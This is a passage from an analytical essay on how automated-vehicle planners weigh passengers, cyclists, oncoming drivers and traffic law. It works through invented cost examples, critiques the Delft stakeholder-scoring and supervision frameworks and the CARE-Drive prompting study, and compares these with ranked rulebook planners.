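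That value overlaps with other items on the list. Highway authorities paint double lines largely to prevent collisions, and Suryana and colleagues told their experts in the scenario that the line forbids crossing "due to safety reasons". A planner that penalizes both crossing the line and endangering oncoming traffic may therefore count the same danger twice.

The four options from the opening example show the effect. Their line costs were 0 for following and 3, 5 and 8 for the close, medium and wide passes. Suppose 2 points of each pass's cost are for the breach itself and the rest for the danger to someone coming the other way. Suppose also that the oncoming driver becomes a stakeholder, with costs of 0, 1, 3 and 6 for that same danger. All weights are 1, and the delay and cyclist costs stay as they were.

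| Option | Total with the line only | Total with the oncoming driver only | Total with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Pass close | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Pass with a medium gap | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| Pass wide | 10 | 8 | 16 |

A planner can count a cyclist twice, for instance by scoring both the cyclist's safety and the legal minimum gap for passing cyclists. If it counts only one of these, the vehicle makes the medium pass. If it counts both, the vehicle follows the cyclist, although the road is no more dangerous. Following may well be the right decision, but here it results from double counting, and elsewhere the same error can push a vehicle over the line.

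On Joseph Raz's view of authority, a directive replaces the reasons it rests on, so anyone who weighs both counts the same reasons twice. The engineer can obey a line on the road or weigh the dangers that justify it, but shouldn't add the two together.

The best reply is that compliance has value beyond the harm that a rule prevents. It makes vehicles more predictable, which Suryana and colleagues include in "roadmanship", a proposed standard under which automated vehicles should be easy to anticipate as well as safe. Predictability is partly a safety benefit, since surprises cause crashes, but people also find it easier to plan and to share a road when others follow the markings. Compliance also matters for equal treatment. If a vehicle crosses the line because its sensors show a clear road, its passenger gets a privilege that the drivers behind, who have to wait for the line to end, don't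 have.

A designer can isolate this value by asking how bad the crossing would be if nobody could be hurt. In the example, the answer is 2 points. Adding 2 to each pass in the oncoming-driver column reproduces the line-only column, and the vehicle makes the medium pass. The figure should be higher if equal treatment matters more than that, but it must exceed 4 for the vehicle to follow rather than pass.

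A policymaker's claim to be heard comes from the right to make law for everyone on the road. That right entitles the policymaker to help decide how interests count, but unlike the cyclist, the policymaker has no interest of their own to be weighed. This role also differs from that of a proxy, which is how Baum suggests representing people whom nobody can ask. If the policymaker were treated as a proxy for oncoming drivers and residents, those people should not also be listed as stakeholders.

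### Letting the passenger choose

Contissa and colleagues propose letting the passenger decide how to weigh lives in an unavoidable crash by setting a knob between altruist and egoist. The passenger's life gets a weight of x and a third party's gets 1 − x. Suppose the knob is at 0.6, swerving would kill the passenger with a probability of 0.5, and staying on course would kill a pedestrian with a probability of 0.9. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course, so the vehicle swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 0.7, the weighted risk of staying on course is only 0.28 and the vehicle does not swerve, although it still would at the impartial setting of 0.5.

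Contissa and colleagues' argument for letting passengers choose the setting is mainly legal. The defence of necessity often excuses people who save their own lives at someone else's expense. A programmer who makes that choice for the vehicle is in no danger and may not have the defence, but a passenger who chooses the setting might. They also expect that manufacturers, left to themselves, would favour the people who buy or hire their vehicles, and that a compulsory impartial setting would deter many people from using the vehicles.

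Very little of this applies behind the slow cyclist, because being late for a meeting is not a necessity. The remaining argument is the passenger's freedom to choose, and the obvious objection is that somebody else bears the result. If the passenger in the four-option example reduces the cyclist's weight from 1 to 0.3, the close pass has a lower weighted total than the medium pass (6.4 against 6.9), so the vehicle chooses the close pass.

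Contissa and colleagues accept that the law should limit how selfish a setting can be. They point out that at a setting of 0.95, the vehicle would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10 percent risk of death. They would hold manufacturers liable for offering illegal settings and expect insurers to charge more for selfish ones. Higher premiums may discourage settings that injure people, but they would do little about close passes, because a frightened cyclist rarely makes an insurance claim.

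Passengers have a better claim to set a weight when the burden falls on them. Lowering the weight on delay from 1 to 0.7 keeps the vehicle behind the cyclist, and hardly anyone could object to a passenger who chooses to wait. Some cars on sale already let the driver choose a driving profile, which raises the same question of who bears the consequences of the choice.

### The case for one mandatory setting

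In *Autonomous cars*, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that passengers would be better off if they could not choose their own car's ethical setting. Their example, as summarised in slides by Pan (2022), involves three people and two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 under selfish settings and 1 under a mandatory setting that minimises harm.

Those figures follow if one car carries two people and the other carries one, each person is equally likely to be travelling alone, and each car is equally likely to decide whose occupants die. An impartial car always saves the pair, so one person dies. A selfish car saves its own occupants, so one person dies if the pair's car decides, as with an impartial car, but two die if the lone traveller's car decides.

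On the same assumptions, this is the risk of death in such a dilemma for Johanna, the driver in Gogoll and Müller's argument:

| Johanna's setting | Others impartial | Others selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 2 in 6 | 4 in 6 |
| Selfish | 1 in 6 | 3 in 6 |

The selfish setting lowers Johanna's risk by 1 in 6, whatever the others do, and raises the risk of each of the other two by 1 in 6. If all three choose it, each faces a risk of 3 in 6, instead of the 2 in 6 they would face if none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off when each person makes the choice that is best for them. A rule that binds all three helps, but promises don't, because Johanna gains by breaking hers even if she trusts the others to keep theirs.

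*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans, with 1,928 participants in total. In the first, 76 percent thought it more moral for a vehicle to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, approval fell to 23 percent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. In another, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that sacrificed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a choice for other people's vehicles and 33 as a choice for the participant's own.

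The participants didn't want the government to require such sacrifices. On a scale of 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a vehicle was 59 without this regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary but counterproductive, because if people put off buying safer vehicles, the delay could cause more deaths than the impartial setting prevents.

*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, which surveyed people in Britain and Japan, reports that every mandated ethical setting attracted fewer prospective buyers than a driverless car with no setting specified. It argues that letting people choose their own settings might therefore save the most lives, at least at first. The comparison slightly favors personal settings, since people who hear nothing about an algorithm may not be thinking about crashes at all. The psychologist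 Kurt Gray told Science News that accidents would fall even if every vehicle protected its passengers, because the vehicles wouldn't speed or drive drunk.

These surveys are weak evidence about ordinary driving, and they don't show that people would refuse to buy a vehicle because it waits behind cyclists. Respondents considered cases of certain death at a time when almost nobody had ridden in an automated vehicle, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinion might change. Krügel and Uhl instead presented situations that involved only risk to a representative sample of Germans, and participants accepted some risk to themselves for the benefit of other road users.

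Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma argument depends on each person being equally likely to be in each position, and this changes when the stakes are the passenger's delay and the cyclist's clearance. Suppose that passing close is worth 2 to the passenger and harms the cyclist by 5. If everyone's vehicle passes close, someone who is the passenger in half of their encounters and the cyclist in the other half gains an average of 1 and loses 2.5, so they should welcome a ban. Someone who is the passenger in 80 percent of their encounters gains 1.6 and loses 1. Anyone who is the passenger in more than about 71 percent is better off when vehicles pass close, and on most roads that describes a lot of people. A mandatory setting that protects cyclists may still be justified, but since it isn't in those people's interest, its defenders have to persuade them that it is fair.

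*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that vehicles should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. That may be possible for crash dilemmas, where a designer can decline to say whom the vehicle should hit. But a designer can't avoid a setting for driving behind a cyclist, because any gap the vehicle leaves implies some balance between the people involved.

### Manufacturers and voters

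If nobody else sets the weights, the manufacturer does. There is some case for this, since the manufacturer knows what its software can detect and may have to pay when something goes wrong. The strongest objection, raised by Contissa and colleagues, is that its customers are the passengers, not the cyclists. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) quotes Nuro as saying that its driverless delivery vehicles can put the safety of people ahead of their own contents, but this is easy to promise when a vehicle carries no passengers. Manufacturers of passenger vehicles also have a financial reason to avoid hitting cyclists, but close passes that frighten people without touching them cost the company much less.

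A vote would give cyclists a say. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a prototype using responses to the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom an automated vehicle should spare in a crash. They modelled the preferences of about 1.3 million visitors, combined the models into one, and used it to predict how those people would vote on dilemmas they had never seen. A planner could in principle predict such a vote at every encounter, without polling anyone again.

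Cyclists would usually lose a vote on the weights. Baum warns of a tyranny of the majority, and also of the opposite problem, in which a few active participants decide for everyone. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned obscenities from the users who talked to it most. The Moral Machine's visitors were volunteers, not a sample of the people whom vehicles will pass. Interested parties can also influence the voters. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* summarises a later paper by Baum, who works at the institute. It treats this influence as a problem for governance as well as ethics, and raises the possibility of using something other than social choice.

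A defender of voting could propose choosing voters at random and giving more votes to those with more at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. That would help the cyclist, who has more to lose from a car passing too close than the passenger has from a minute's delay. But someone would first have to measure everyone's stakes, and that is most of what the vote was meant to decide.

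### A regulator who has to give reasons

Claudia Brändle and Michael Schmidt apply John Rawls's idea of public reason to automated vehicles in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (2021). Citizens of a free society will continue to hold incompatible moral and religious views, so rules that bind them all should rest on moral beliefs they share, not on one group's complete theory of ethics. Himmelreich similarly argues that the ethics of technology needs political philosophy, because people who disagree about what is right still have to settle who may decide and on what grounds.

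This excludes some arguments. Németh's case against leaving the permitted road appeals to a Protestant idea of hubris, so it could persuade a believer but couldn't by itself justify a legal requirement. He also argues that people nearby can predict the movement of a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, which could justify a requirement because it doesn't depend on theology.

The main objection is that the reasons people share are too general to settle specific numbers. Almost everyone agrees that cyclists should be safe and that people's time matters, but nobody can derive a gap of 1.2 or 1.5 m from that. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving shows how far such agreement may go. It ranks human life above other interests and forbids vehicles to weigh lives by personal characteristics, but it doesn't specify how much passenger delay is acceptable to give a cyclist more room. Kirchmair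 (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, calls the law's treatment of moral dilemmas "(non-)regulation".

Legislators choose a number that no principle dictates whenever they set a speed limit. Under public reason, they should publish their grounds, keep the number within the range those grounds support, and change it when the evidence changes. A cyclist who thinks the gap is too small then knows whom to complain to. Regulators can still give in to the industry or to a majority that drives, so this argument supports only a regulator whose reasons outsiders can check, not one that approves a manufacturer's weights in private. Such a regulator has a better claim than the passenger, the manufacturer or a running vote to decide when a vehicle may cross a double line and the minimum room it must leave a cyclist. The passenger can keep the choices whose drawbacks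 fall only on the passenger.

### Risk without benefit

When an automated vehicle passes a cyclist, the passenger saves time and the cyclist takes on some risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers who expose each other to similar risks may meet this condition. A child who cycles but never rides in an automated vehicle benefits much less from such a system, and in most countries is too young to vote on it.

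One reply is that cyclists also gain if automated vehicles crash less often than human drivers. That is a good reason to allow the vehicles on the road, but it doesn't justify any particular close pass, since a cyclist could have both the safer vehicles and the wider gap. Another reply is that the planner already counts the cyclist's vulnerability, because it predicts worse injuries for someone not protected by a vehicle body. That is true, so adding weight because cyclists are easily hurt would count the same harm twice, as happened with the line and the oncoming driver. Any extra weight has to rest instead on the fact that the cyclist gets nothing from the manoeuvre and never agreed to it.

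Even then, a larger weight may be the wrong response, because a long enough passenger delay can still outweigh the risk. Someone who objects to bearing risk for another person's convenience wants a limit on that risk, however much the passenger gains.

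## A stakeholder-weighted score tested in simulation

The Delft group has built the kind of objective that earlier sections examined with invented numbers. Its scoring framework adds up how well a trajectory suits a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. A separate supervision framework makes the vehicle search for a new trajectory when the current one suits any one of them too poorly. Suryana and colleagues tested the scoring framework on the road with the slow cyclist and the double line, and the supervision framework in a similar encounter. Both tests were computer simulations with one vehicle, one cyclist and no oncoming traffic.

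### How the score works

At each time step, a formula for each stakeholder gives the vehicle a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The framework averages each stakeholder's scores over the whole trajectory and combines the averages:

S = B × (w1·F1 + w2·F2 + w3·F3)

F1, F2 and F3 are the averages for the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. The weights w1, w2 and w3 add up to 1, and B is a balance factor that depends on the weights. The general version allows each stakeholder several reasons, each with its own weight, but in the simulation each stakeholder has only one reason.

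| Stakeholder | Score of 1 | Score otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Vehicle on its own side of the line | e^(−0.2x), at x metres over the line |
| Driver | Vehicle more than 12 m from the cyclist, or within 12 m for less than 10 s so far | e^(−0.2(t − 10)), after t seconds within 12 m |
| Cyclist, safety | Vehicle more than 8 m away | e^(−0.2(8 − d)), at a distance of d metres |
| Cyclist, comfort | Vehicle more than 8 m away, or within 8 m for less than 5 s so far | e^(−0.2(t − 5)), after t seconds within 8 m |

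The cyclist's score is the safety part multiplied by the comfort part. The scoring framework gives no numerical values for the distance and time limits, so the limits in the table come from the supervision framework, which uses the same functions. A decay rate of 0.2 means that each metre or second beyond a limit cuts the score by about 18 percent. For example, a vehicle that has followed the cyclist closely for 10 seconds and is now 6 m away scores 0.67 for safety and 0.37 for comfort, so the cyclist's score is 0.25.

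Suryana and colleagues took the limits from studies of how cyclists and drivers behave. The exponential shape has less support. For it, they cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people overweight low probabilities, but that finding concerns probabilities, not distances or times. They describe the functions as a representative model that others can adjust.

### The result at equal weights

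The simulated vehicle first follows the cyclist. When the vehicle's score drops below 0.7, the planner produces the four trajectories described earlier. Suryana and colleagues obtained them by experimenting with the part of the planner that guides its search.

When each stakeholder had a weight of one third, the close pass, which left the smallest gap, scored highest and following scored lowest. When Suryana and colleagues varied the weights, the close pass won if the driver had most of the weight, the wide pass if the cyclist did, and following if the policymaker did. Small changes in the weights could switch the choice abruptly, as happens with weighted sums in general. They describe no case in which the medium pass won.

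They do not recommend the close pass, which breaks the traffic rules and, they acknowledge, conflicts with what the public expects of automated vehicles. In their view, the framework shows a tension between complying with the rules and other concerns.

They also list several limits. They do not settle what the right weights are or whether they should change with the situation. The framework assumes that the formulas represent people's reasons correctly, which nobody has checked with actual cyclists or drivers. The scenario leaves out dense traffic, negotiation among several road users and long-term planning.

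### Why the smallest gap won

The result at equal weights follows largely from the shape of two curves, so it is less of a finding about how to balance three people's interests than it appears. With the road dimensions used earlier, a vehicle that stays in its lane passes half a metre from the cyclist. The table gives the scores when the vehicle is beside the cyclist, with the crossing measured from the vehicle's side. It leaves out the cyclist's comfort and the driver's score, the latter because it is much the same for every pass.

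| Gap | Distance over the line | Policymaker | Cyclist | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.82 | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Doubling the gap from 1 m to 2 m raises the cyclist's score by only 0.05, although on a real road it could turn a frightening pass into a comfortable one. Even a gap of zero would score 0.20. The 8 m limit makes sense for a vehicle behind the cyclist, but the formula also applies it to a vehicle alongside. On a road 7 m wide, every passing gap is far below the limit, where the curve is nearly flat.

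The policymaker's score falls by 0.16 over the same change, three times as much as the cyclist's score rises. With a common decay rate, each score changes by about a fifth of its own value per metre, so the higher score changes faster. The policymaker's score is higher throughout the table, so at equal weights any extra room beyond the line lowers the total. If the formula measures from the middle of the vehicle instead, extra room lowers the total once the gap exceeds 1.4 m.

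The curves also explain why the medium pass scores poorly. As the gap widens, the policymaker's score falls quickly at first and then more slowly, while the cyclist's score rises slowly at first and then faster. The total is therefore always higher at one end of the range than in the middle. With the five gaps in the table, the vehicle leaves half a metre until the cyclist's weight reaches three times the policymaker's, then jumps to 2.5 m, and no weights select a gap in between.

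Averaging over time makes both effects small without changing which is larger. If the vehicle spends 2 seconds of a 20-second trajectory beside the cyclist, a gap of 2 m instead of 1 m raises the cyclist's average by about 0.005. With a weight of one third, that adds less than 0.002 to the total. A small difference elsewhere in the trajectory, such as an extra half second of impatience for the driver, can outweigh it.

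Crossing the line also lowers the policymaker's average score only slightly, to 0.96 for a vehicle that spends 4 of the 20 seconds a metre over it. If following the cyclist instead would lower the driver's average by half a point, and the cyclist's score is the same either way, the policymaker's weight must be about 14 times the driver's to keep the vehicle from crossing.

### A delay that the score does not register

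Following the cyclist scored lowest because it lowers two stakeholders' scores. The driver's score falls after 10 seconds close behind the cyclist, and the cyclist's comfort falls after 5. Only the policymaker remains satisfied. Counting both effects is reasonable because they happen to different people, but both depend on how closely the vehicle follows.

The following table applies the formulas to 30 seconds behind the cyclist at three distances, with equal weights:

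| Following distance | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 10 m | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 13 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The passenger loses the same amount of time in every row. The driver's formula measures time spent close to the cyclist, not time lost, so it stops lowering the score once the vehicle drops back more than 12 m. At 13 m, the vehicle could travel at 5 km/h for an hour and still get the maximum score for every stakeholder. No pass could score higher, whatever the weights, because every pass brings the vehicle within 8 m of the cyclist.

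The four candidates did not include this trajectory, so the simulation compared the passes only with a poor version of following. A planner free to choose its own following distance would have found it. Dropping back may well be what a considerate driver should do on this road, but the framework would score it as perfect agreement among the three people even though one of them would miss a meeting.

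### What the balance factor does

Suryana and colleagues added B because they think that humans lose meaningful control when a system ignores a relevant person's reasons altogether. B compares the weights with an ideal set, normally equal weights:

B = (1 − D/L) × M

D is the root-mean-square difference between the actual and ideal weights. L is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights, which is 0.577 for three equal weights. M is the smallest ratio of a weight to its ideal value. B is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any stakeholder has zero weight.

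For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, D is 0.189 and M is 0.6, so the formula gives (1 − 0.189/0.577) × 0.6, or 0.404. Suryana and colleagues report 0.487, which equals (1 − 0.189) × 0.6, so they appear to have left out the division by L. Suryana's doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), includes both frameworks and repeats the formula and the figure of 0.487.

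The discrepancy does not affect the vehicle's behaviour. B depends only on the weights, so for any given weights it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number. If two trajectories have weighted sums of 0.8 and 0.7, the first ranks higher whether B is 0.404, 0.487 or 1.

This conflicts with one claim Suryana and colleagues make for the factor. They write that changing the weights may not be enough to change the decision, and that a designer who wants strict compliance must sometimes update B as well. Updating B cannot change which trajectory the vehicle chooses unless the weights also change. Updating B could matter if the planner compared different sets of weights, and their wording about favouring certain "weighting schemes" suggests something like this. But their selection rule compares only trajectories, with the weights already fixed.

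B also does little to protect a stakeholder who is given little weight. If one weight is exactly zero, every trajectory scores zero and the framework cannot choose between them. This explains the ties that Suryana and colleagues report along the edges of their chart, where one stakeholder has no weight. If the cyclist's weight is 0.01, B is small but positive, and the vehicle chooses almost as if the cyclist were not there.

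B penalises the designer's choice of weights, but a factor that depends on the trajectory could penalise any trajectory that scores badly for one stakeholder. Suppose one trajectory gives the three stakeholders scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives each of them 0.6. At equal weights, the first has the higher total, 0.67 to 0.60. Multiplying each total by the trajectory's lowest individual score changes the totals to 0.13 and 0.36, so the second then has the higher total.

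That difference matters because Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could apply the framework during type approval, the official check that a vehicle model must pass before sale, without seeing the manufacturer's source code. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, even a trajectory that suits everyone perfectly scores only 0.404. With 14 times as much weight on the policymaker as on each of the others, the setting that the earlier calculation suggested for obeying the line, the highest possible score is about 0.06. A regulator who relied on this score alone would mark a vehicle down for its priorities, however well it behaved. The individual stakeholder scores would be more informative.

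They also suggest working backwards from a chosen trajectory to the weights that could have produced it. As with any weighted sum, this gives only a range of possible weights.

### Thresholds as constraints and as triggers

The supervision framework uses the same scores as constraints instead of adding them up. Suryana and colleagues require every stakeholder's score to be at least 0.7, and they also require the vehicle to avoid collisions and stay within its physical limits.

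In the simulation, these thresholds only trigger replanning. When any score falls below 0.7, the planner searches for a new path and may lower the weight on the oncoming lane. The new path does not have to keep the scores above 0.7.

Of the trip times given earlier, the 35 seconds for following was measured without supervision and the 18 seconds for overtaking with it. Without supervision, the vehicle followed the cyclist in a stop-and-go pattern. The driver's score began to fall at 10 seconds and was near zero by the end, while the cyclist's score fluctuated and declined. With supervision, the driver's score set off the trigger at 11.5 seconds, and the vehicle overtook. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the pass, and all three scores then returned to 1.

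According to the formula, the driver's score reaches 0.7 after 11.8 seconds close behind the cyclist, which nearly matches the simulation. So in this encounter the supervision framework did what a timer of about 12 seconds would have done. Any rule that allowed overtaking at that moment would have saved the same 17 seconds. The trial does show that such a check can run alongside an existing planner and controller and report which stakeholder's score triggered it.

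The vehicle could not have made this pass on the 7 m road if the thresholds had been enforced. To keep the cyclist's score at 0.7, the vehicle must stay at least 6.2 m away, but even at the far edge of the road it would be only about 4 m from the cyclist. Under the policymaker's threshold, it also cannot go more than about 1.8 m over the line. Following closely meets the driver's threshold for less than 12 seconds. The only lasting way to meet all three thresholds is again to stay more than 12 m behind the cyclist.

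Using the thresholds as triggers avoids this problem but no longer guarantees each stakeholder a minimum score. Passing the cyclist should also set off the trigger again, because the cyclist's score is below 0.7 whenever the vehicle is alongside.

A common threshold of 0.7 also affects the stakeholders very differently. The driver's score falls to 0.7 less than 2 seconds after the wait passes the 10-second limit, while the policymaker's score falls to 0.7 when the vehicle is 1.8 m over the line. The middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 m from the line, so a vehicle centred there scores just above 0.7 and the policymaker does not object.

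The trigger does not indicate how to raise a low score. If the cyclist's score falls because the vehicle is following too closely, dropping back would raise it at once, but lowering the penalty for using the oncoming lane encourages the vehicle to pass. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between stakeholders, and they leave the choice among alternatives to later work. They also note that a threshold cannot capture how drivers judge oncoming traffic or visibility on hilly roads. Raising the threshold shortens periods of poor treatment but causes more replanning and takes more computing time.

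The published formula for the cyclist's safety also has a reversed sign. As printed, it gives a score of about 4 at a distance of 1 m, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the score rises as the vehicle gets closer. This is probably a printing error, since the reported score fell during the pass. The scoring framework has the correct sign, but Suryana's dissertation reproduces both versions.

### What better functions would fix

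Different formulas would solve many of these problems. The driver's score could measure the time lost compared with driving at the speed limit, so that dropping back would no longer hide the delay. The cyclist's score could use separate limits for a vehicle behind and a vehicle alongside. It could also give more weight to the worst moment of a trajectory, instead of averaging it with many harmless ones. Suryana presents the plain average as one option among several.

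Suppose the cyclist's score for a vehicle alongside is 1 at gaps of 2 m or more and falls with a decay rate of 2 per metre below that. With equal weights and the same road and stakeholders, the half-metre pass in the earlier table then has a sum of 1.05 and the 2 m pass has a sum of 1.74, so the wide pass now scores better. The simulation result favouring the smallest gap is therefore not evidence that a fair balance of interests favours close passes, or that weighted scores always lead to them.

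Even with the improved formula, the half-metre pass again scores best once the policymaker's weight is more than about 3.7 times the cyclist's. So among the passes, giving more weight to the law makes the vehicle leave the cyclist less room. A better formula changes the weight at which this happens, but only a limit on the cyclist's risk prevents it.

Equal weights would not be neutral even with better formulas. On this road, the policymaker's score cannot fall below about 0.5, even at the far edge of the oncoming lane, while the driver's can fall almost to 0. With weights of one third each, the driver's score therefore changes the total about twice as much as the policymaker's over their full ranges. Stretching the policymaker's scale to run from 0 to 1 would remove this difference, but the earlier objection to equal ranges would then apply, because the far edge of the oncoming lane would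 count as no worse than a long wait.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

In *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, the conference version of the scoring work, which appeared in December 2025, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues conclude that everyday ethical decisions are highly sensitive to the weights. The calculations above suggest that these decisions are at least as sensitive to the formulas, which the simulation did not vary.

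In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues no longer used explicit weights. They gave three versions of GPT-4.1, a vision-language model from OpenAI, a description of a similar encounter and asked whether to overtake. Some prompts also included 13 kinds of human reasons. In those prompts, they told the model to put avoiding physical harm first and to weigh the other reasons against each other. This is closer to giving one goal priority and taking a weighted sum of the rest than to combining everything in a single sum.

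Without the reasons in the prompt, all three versions stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs. With them, the largest version overtook in 20 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason step by step. The smallest version never overtook unless it was told to reason step by step. The reasons therefore affected the decision, which is part of what the tracking condition requires.

It is less clear whether they affected it in the right way. Suryana and colleagues chose the prompt that best matched a majority of experts, who favoured overtaking, and then varied the scene with an oncoming vehicle. In a statistical analysis of the results, the chance of overtaking rose sensibly, from 12 to 74 percent, when the time to a collision with that vehicle increased from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds. But telling the model that the passenger was in a hurry lowered the chance from 12 to 6 percent, and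 the time already spent behind the cyclist, which set off the supervision framework, had no significant effect.

Limiting the explanation to a few sentences cut the chance of overtaking to 0.2 percent, although the length of an explanation is not a reason for or against overtaking. In another comparison with no length limit, the chosen prompt led to overtaking in 28 of 30 runs with an oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away, but in only 23 on an empty road. A system that accounted for the oncoming driver's safety should have overtaken more often on the empty road. The group left out newer models because of access and cost, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

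Suryana's dissertation, defended in June 2026, also moves away from a plain sum. Suryana concludes that human reasons cannot be represented as "fixed cost terms", because their meaning and importance depend on the situation, and that the safety of vulnerable road users should come first. Suryana also states in the final chapter that these users' safety consistently received the highest weight when the framework evaluated trajectories in safety-critical interactions. However, the simulation in the dissertation started from three equal weights and then varied them.

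One principle Suryana draws from interviews with experts is that a vehicle should not break a traffic rule only for its occupants' convenience. The supervision framework sent the vehicle into the oncoming lane because the driver's score had fallen. Suryana has not yet built the experts' order of priorities into the scoring framework and tested the result.

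## Planners that rank rules or share out risk

Planners that rank concerns are older than the Delft score. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* how their company, nuTonomy, specified the behaviour of its automated vehicles with a ranked set of rules. Other groups have kept a weighted cost function but changed its terms to the risk of injury to each road user and a measure of how evenly the vehicle spreads that risk.

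### How a rulebook compares trajectories

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that scores every possible course of events, from zero for full compliance to higher numbers for worse violations. Censi and colleagues focus on how the score grows because they expect that a vehicle will sometimes have to break a rule. A speed-limit rule that scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it gives a vehicle that has already exceeded the limit no reason to slow down. They prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a vehicle that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes. No trajectory is forbidden outright, so the planner can always choose the least bad one.

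The rulebook's order of priority may be partial. One rule can outrank another, two rules can share a rank, or two rules can have no defined order between them. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When all the rules are ranked in a single order with no ties, this is ordinary lexicographic priority.

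Their main example is an obstacle in the vehicle's lane and four ways of dealing with it:

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second |
| c: swing out and pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third |
| d: swing out by a longer route | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

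Suppose that not being blocked ranks highest, path length ranks lowest, and clearance and lane keeping lie between them, with neither ranked above the other. Then b beats a, c beats d, and d beats a. But b and c are incomparable, since b is worse on clearance, c is worse on lane keeping, and no higher rule separates them. Ranking one of the two middle rules above the other completes the order, which from best to worst is b, c, d, a if lane keeping ranks higher and c, d, b, a if clearance does. When Censi and colleagues gave both versions to their research car's planner, it passed a stationary vehicle too closely with lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the boundary to leave room with clearance ranked higher.

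How the vehicle treats a slow cyclist depends largely on whether the designer counts the cyclist as an obstacle that blocks the road. If so, under the rulebook that puts lane keeping first, the vehicle passes with half a metre to spare on the 7 m road, which is the worst result for the cyclist. If the cyclist counts only as a cause of delay, and delay ranks at the bottom, the vehicle stays behind under the same rulebook.

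An incomplete order can still eliminate options. Suppose that, in the opening example, the line and the cyclist both outrank delay but are not ranked against each other. Following (line penalty 0, cyclist penalty 3) then beats the close pass (3 and 8) on both, and it beats the medium pass (5 and 3) on the line while matching it on the cyclist. Only following and the wide pass (8 and 1) survive. The rulebook eliminates the medium pass, which the equally weighted sum chose, without anyone having to decide whether the law or the cyclist matters more. This result is fragile, because the medium pass would also survive if the vehicle followed a little too closely and its cyclist penalty rose from 3 to 4.

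### Where weights are allowed

A rulebook can contain weighted sums, but only among rules of equal rank. Censi and colleagues allow a designer to add a priority between two rules, merge rules of the same rank into one, or add a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these changes reverses a preference set by the original rulebook. The merged rule can be a weighted sum with positive weights, or any other function that rises with each violation.

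If the line and the cyclist share a rank, a designer can add their costs. At equal weights, following totals 3, the close pass 11, the medium pass 8 and the wide pass 9, so the vehicle follows. It chooses the wide pass only when the cyclist's weight is more than four times the line's. The passenger's delay can be 8 or 800 without affecting either result, because it sits on a lower rank and only breaks ties. If delay were added to the same sum, a long enough wait could make the vehicle prefer the close pass to following.

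I would put more weight on this theorem than on any particular ranking, because it allows a division of labour.

A regulator could fix the upper ranks and let each manufacturer refine the rest, since the refinements can't overturn what the regulator settled. A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this, because a new term with large enough values can reverse any earlier comparison. Censi and colleagues want roughly this ranked arrangement, and think that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate, not from engineers. Their own code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in a dozen ranked groups. The theorem doesn't cover a rule inserted in the middle. If a legislature adds a minimum passing gap above lane keeping,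 old verdicts may change and need to be checked again.

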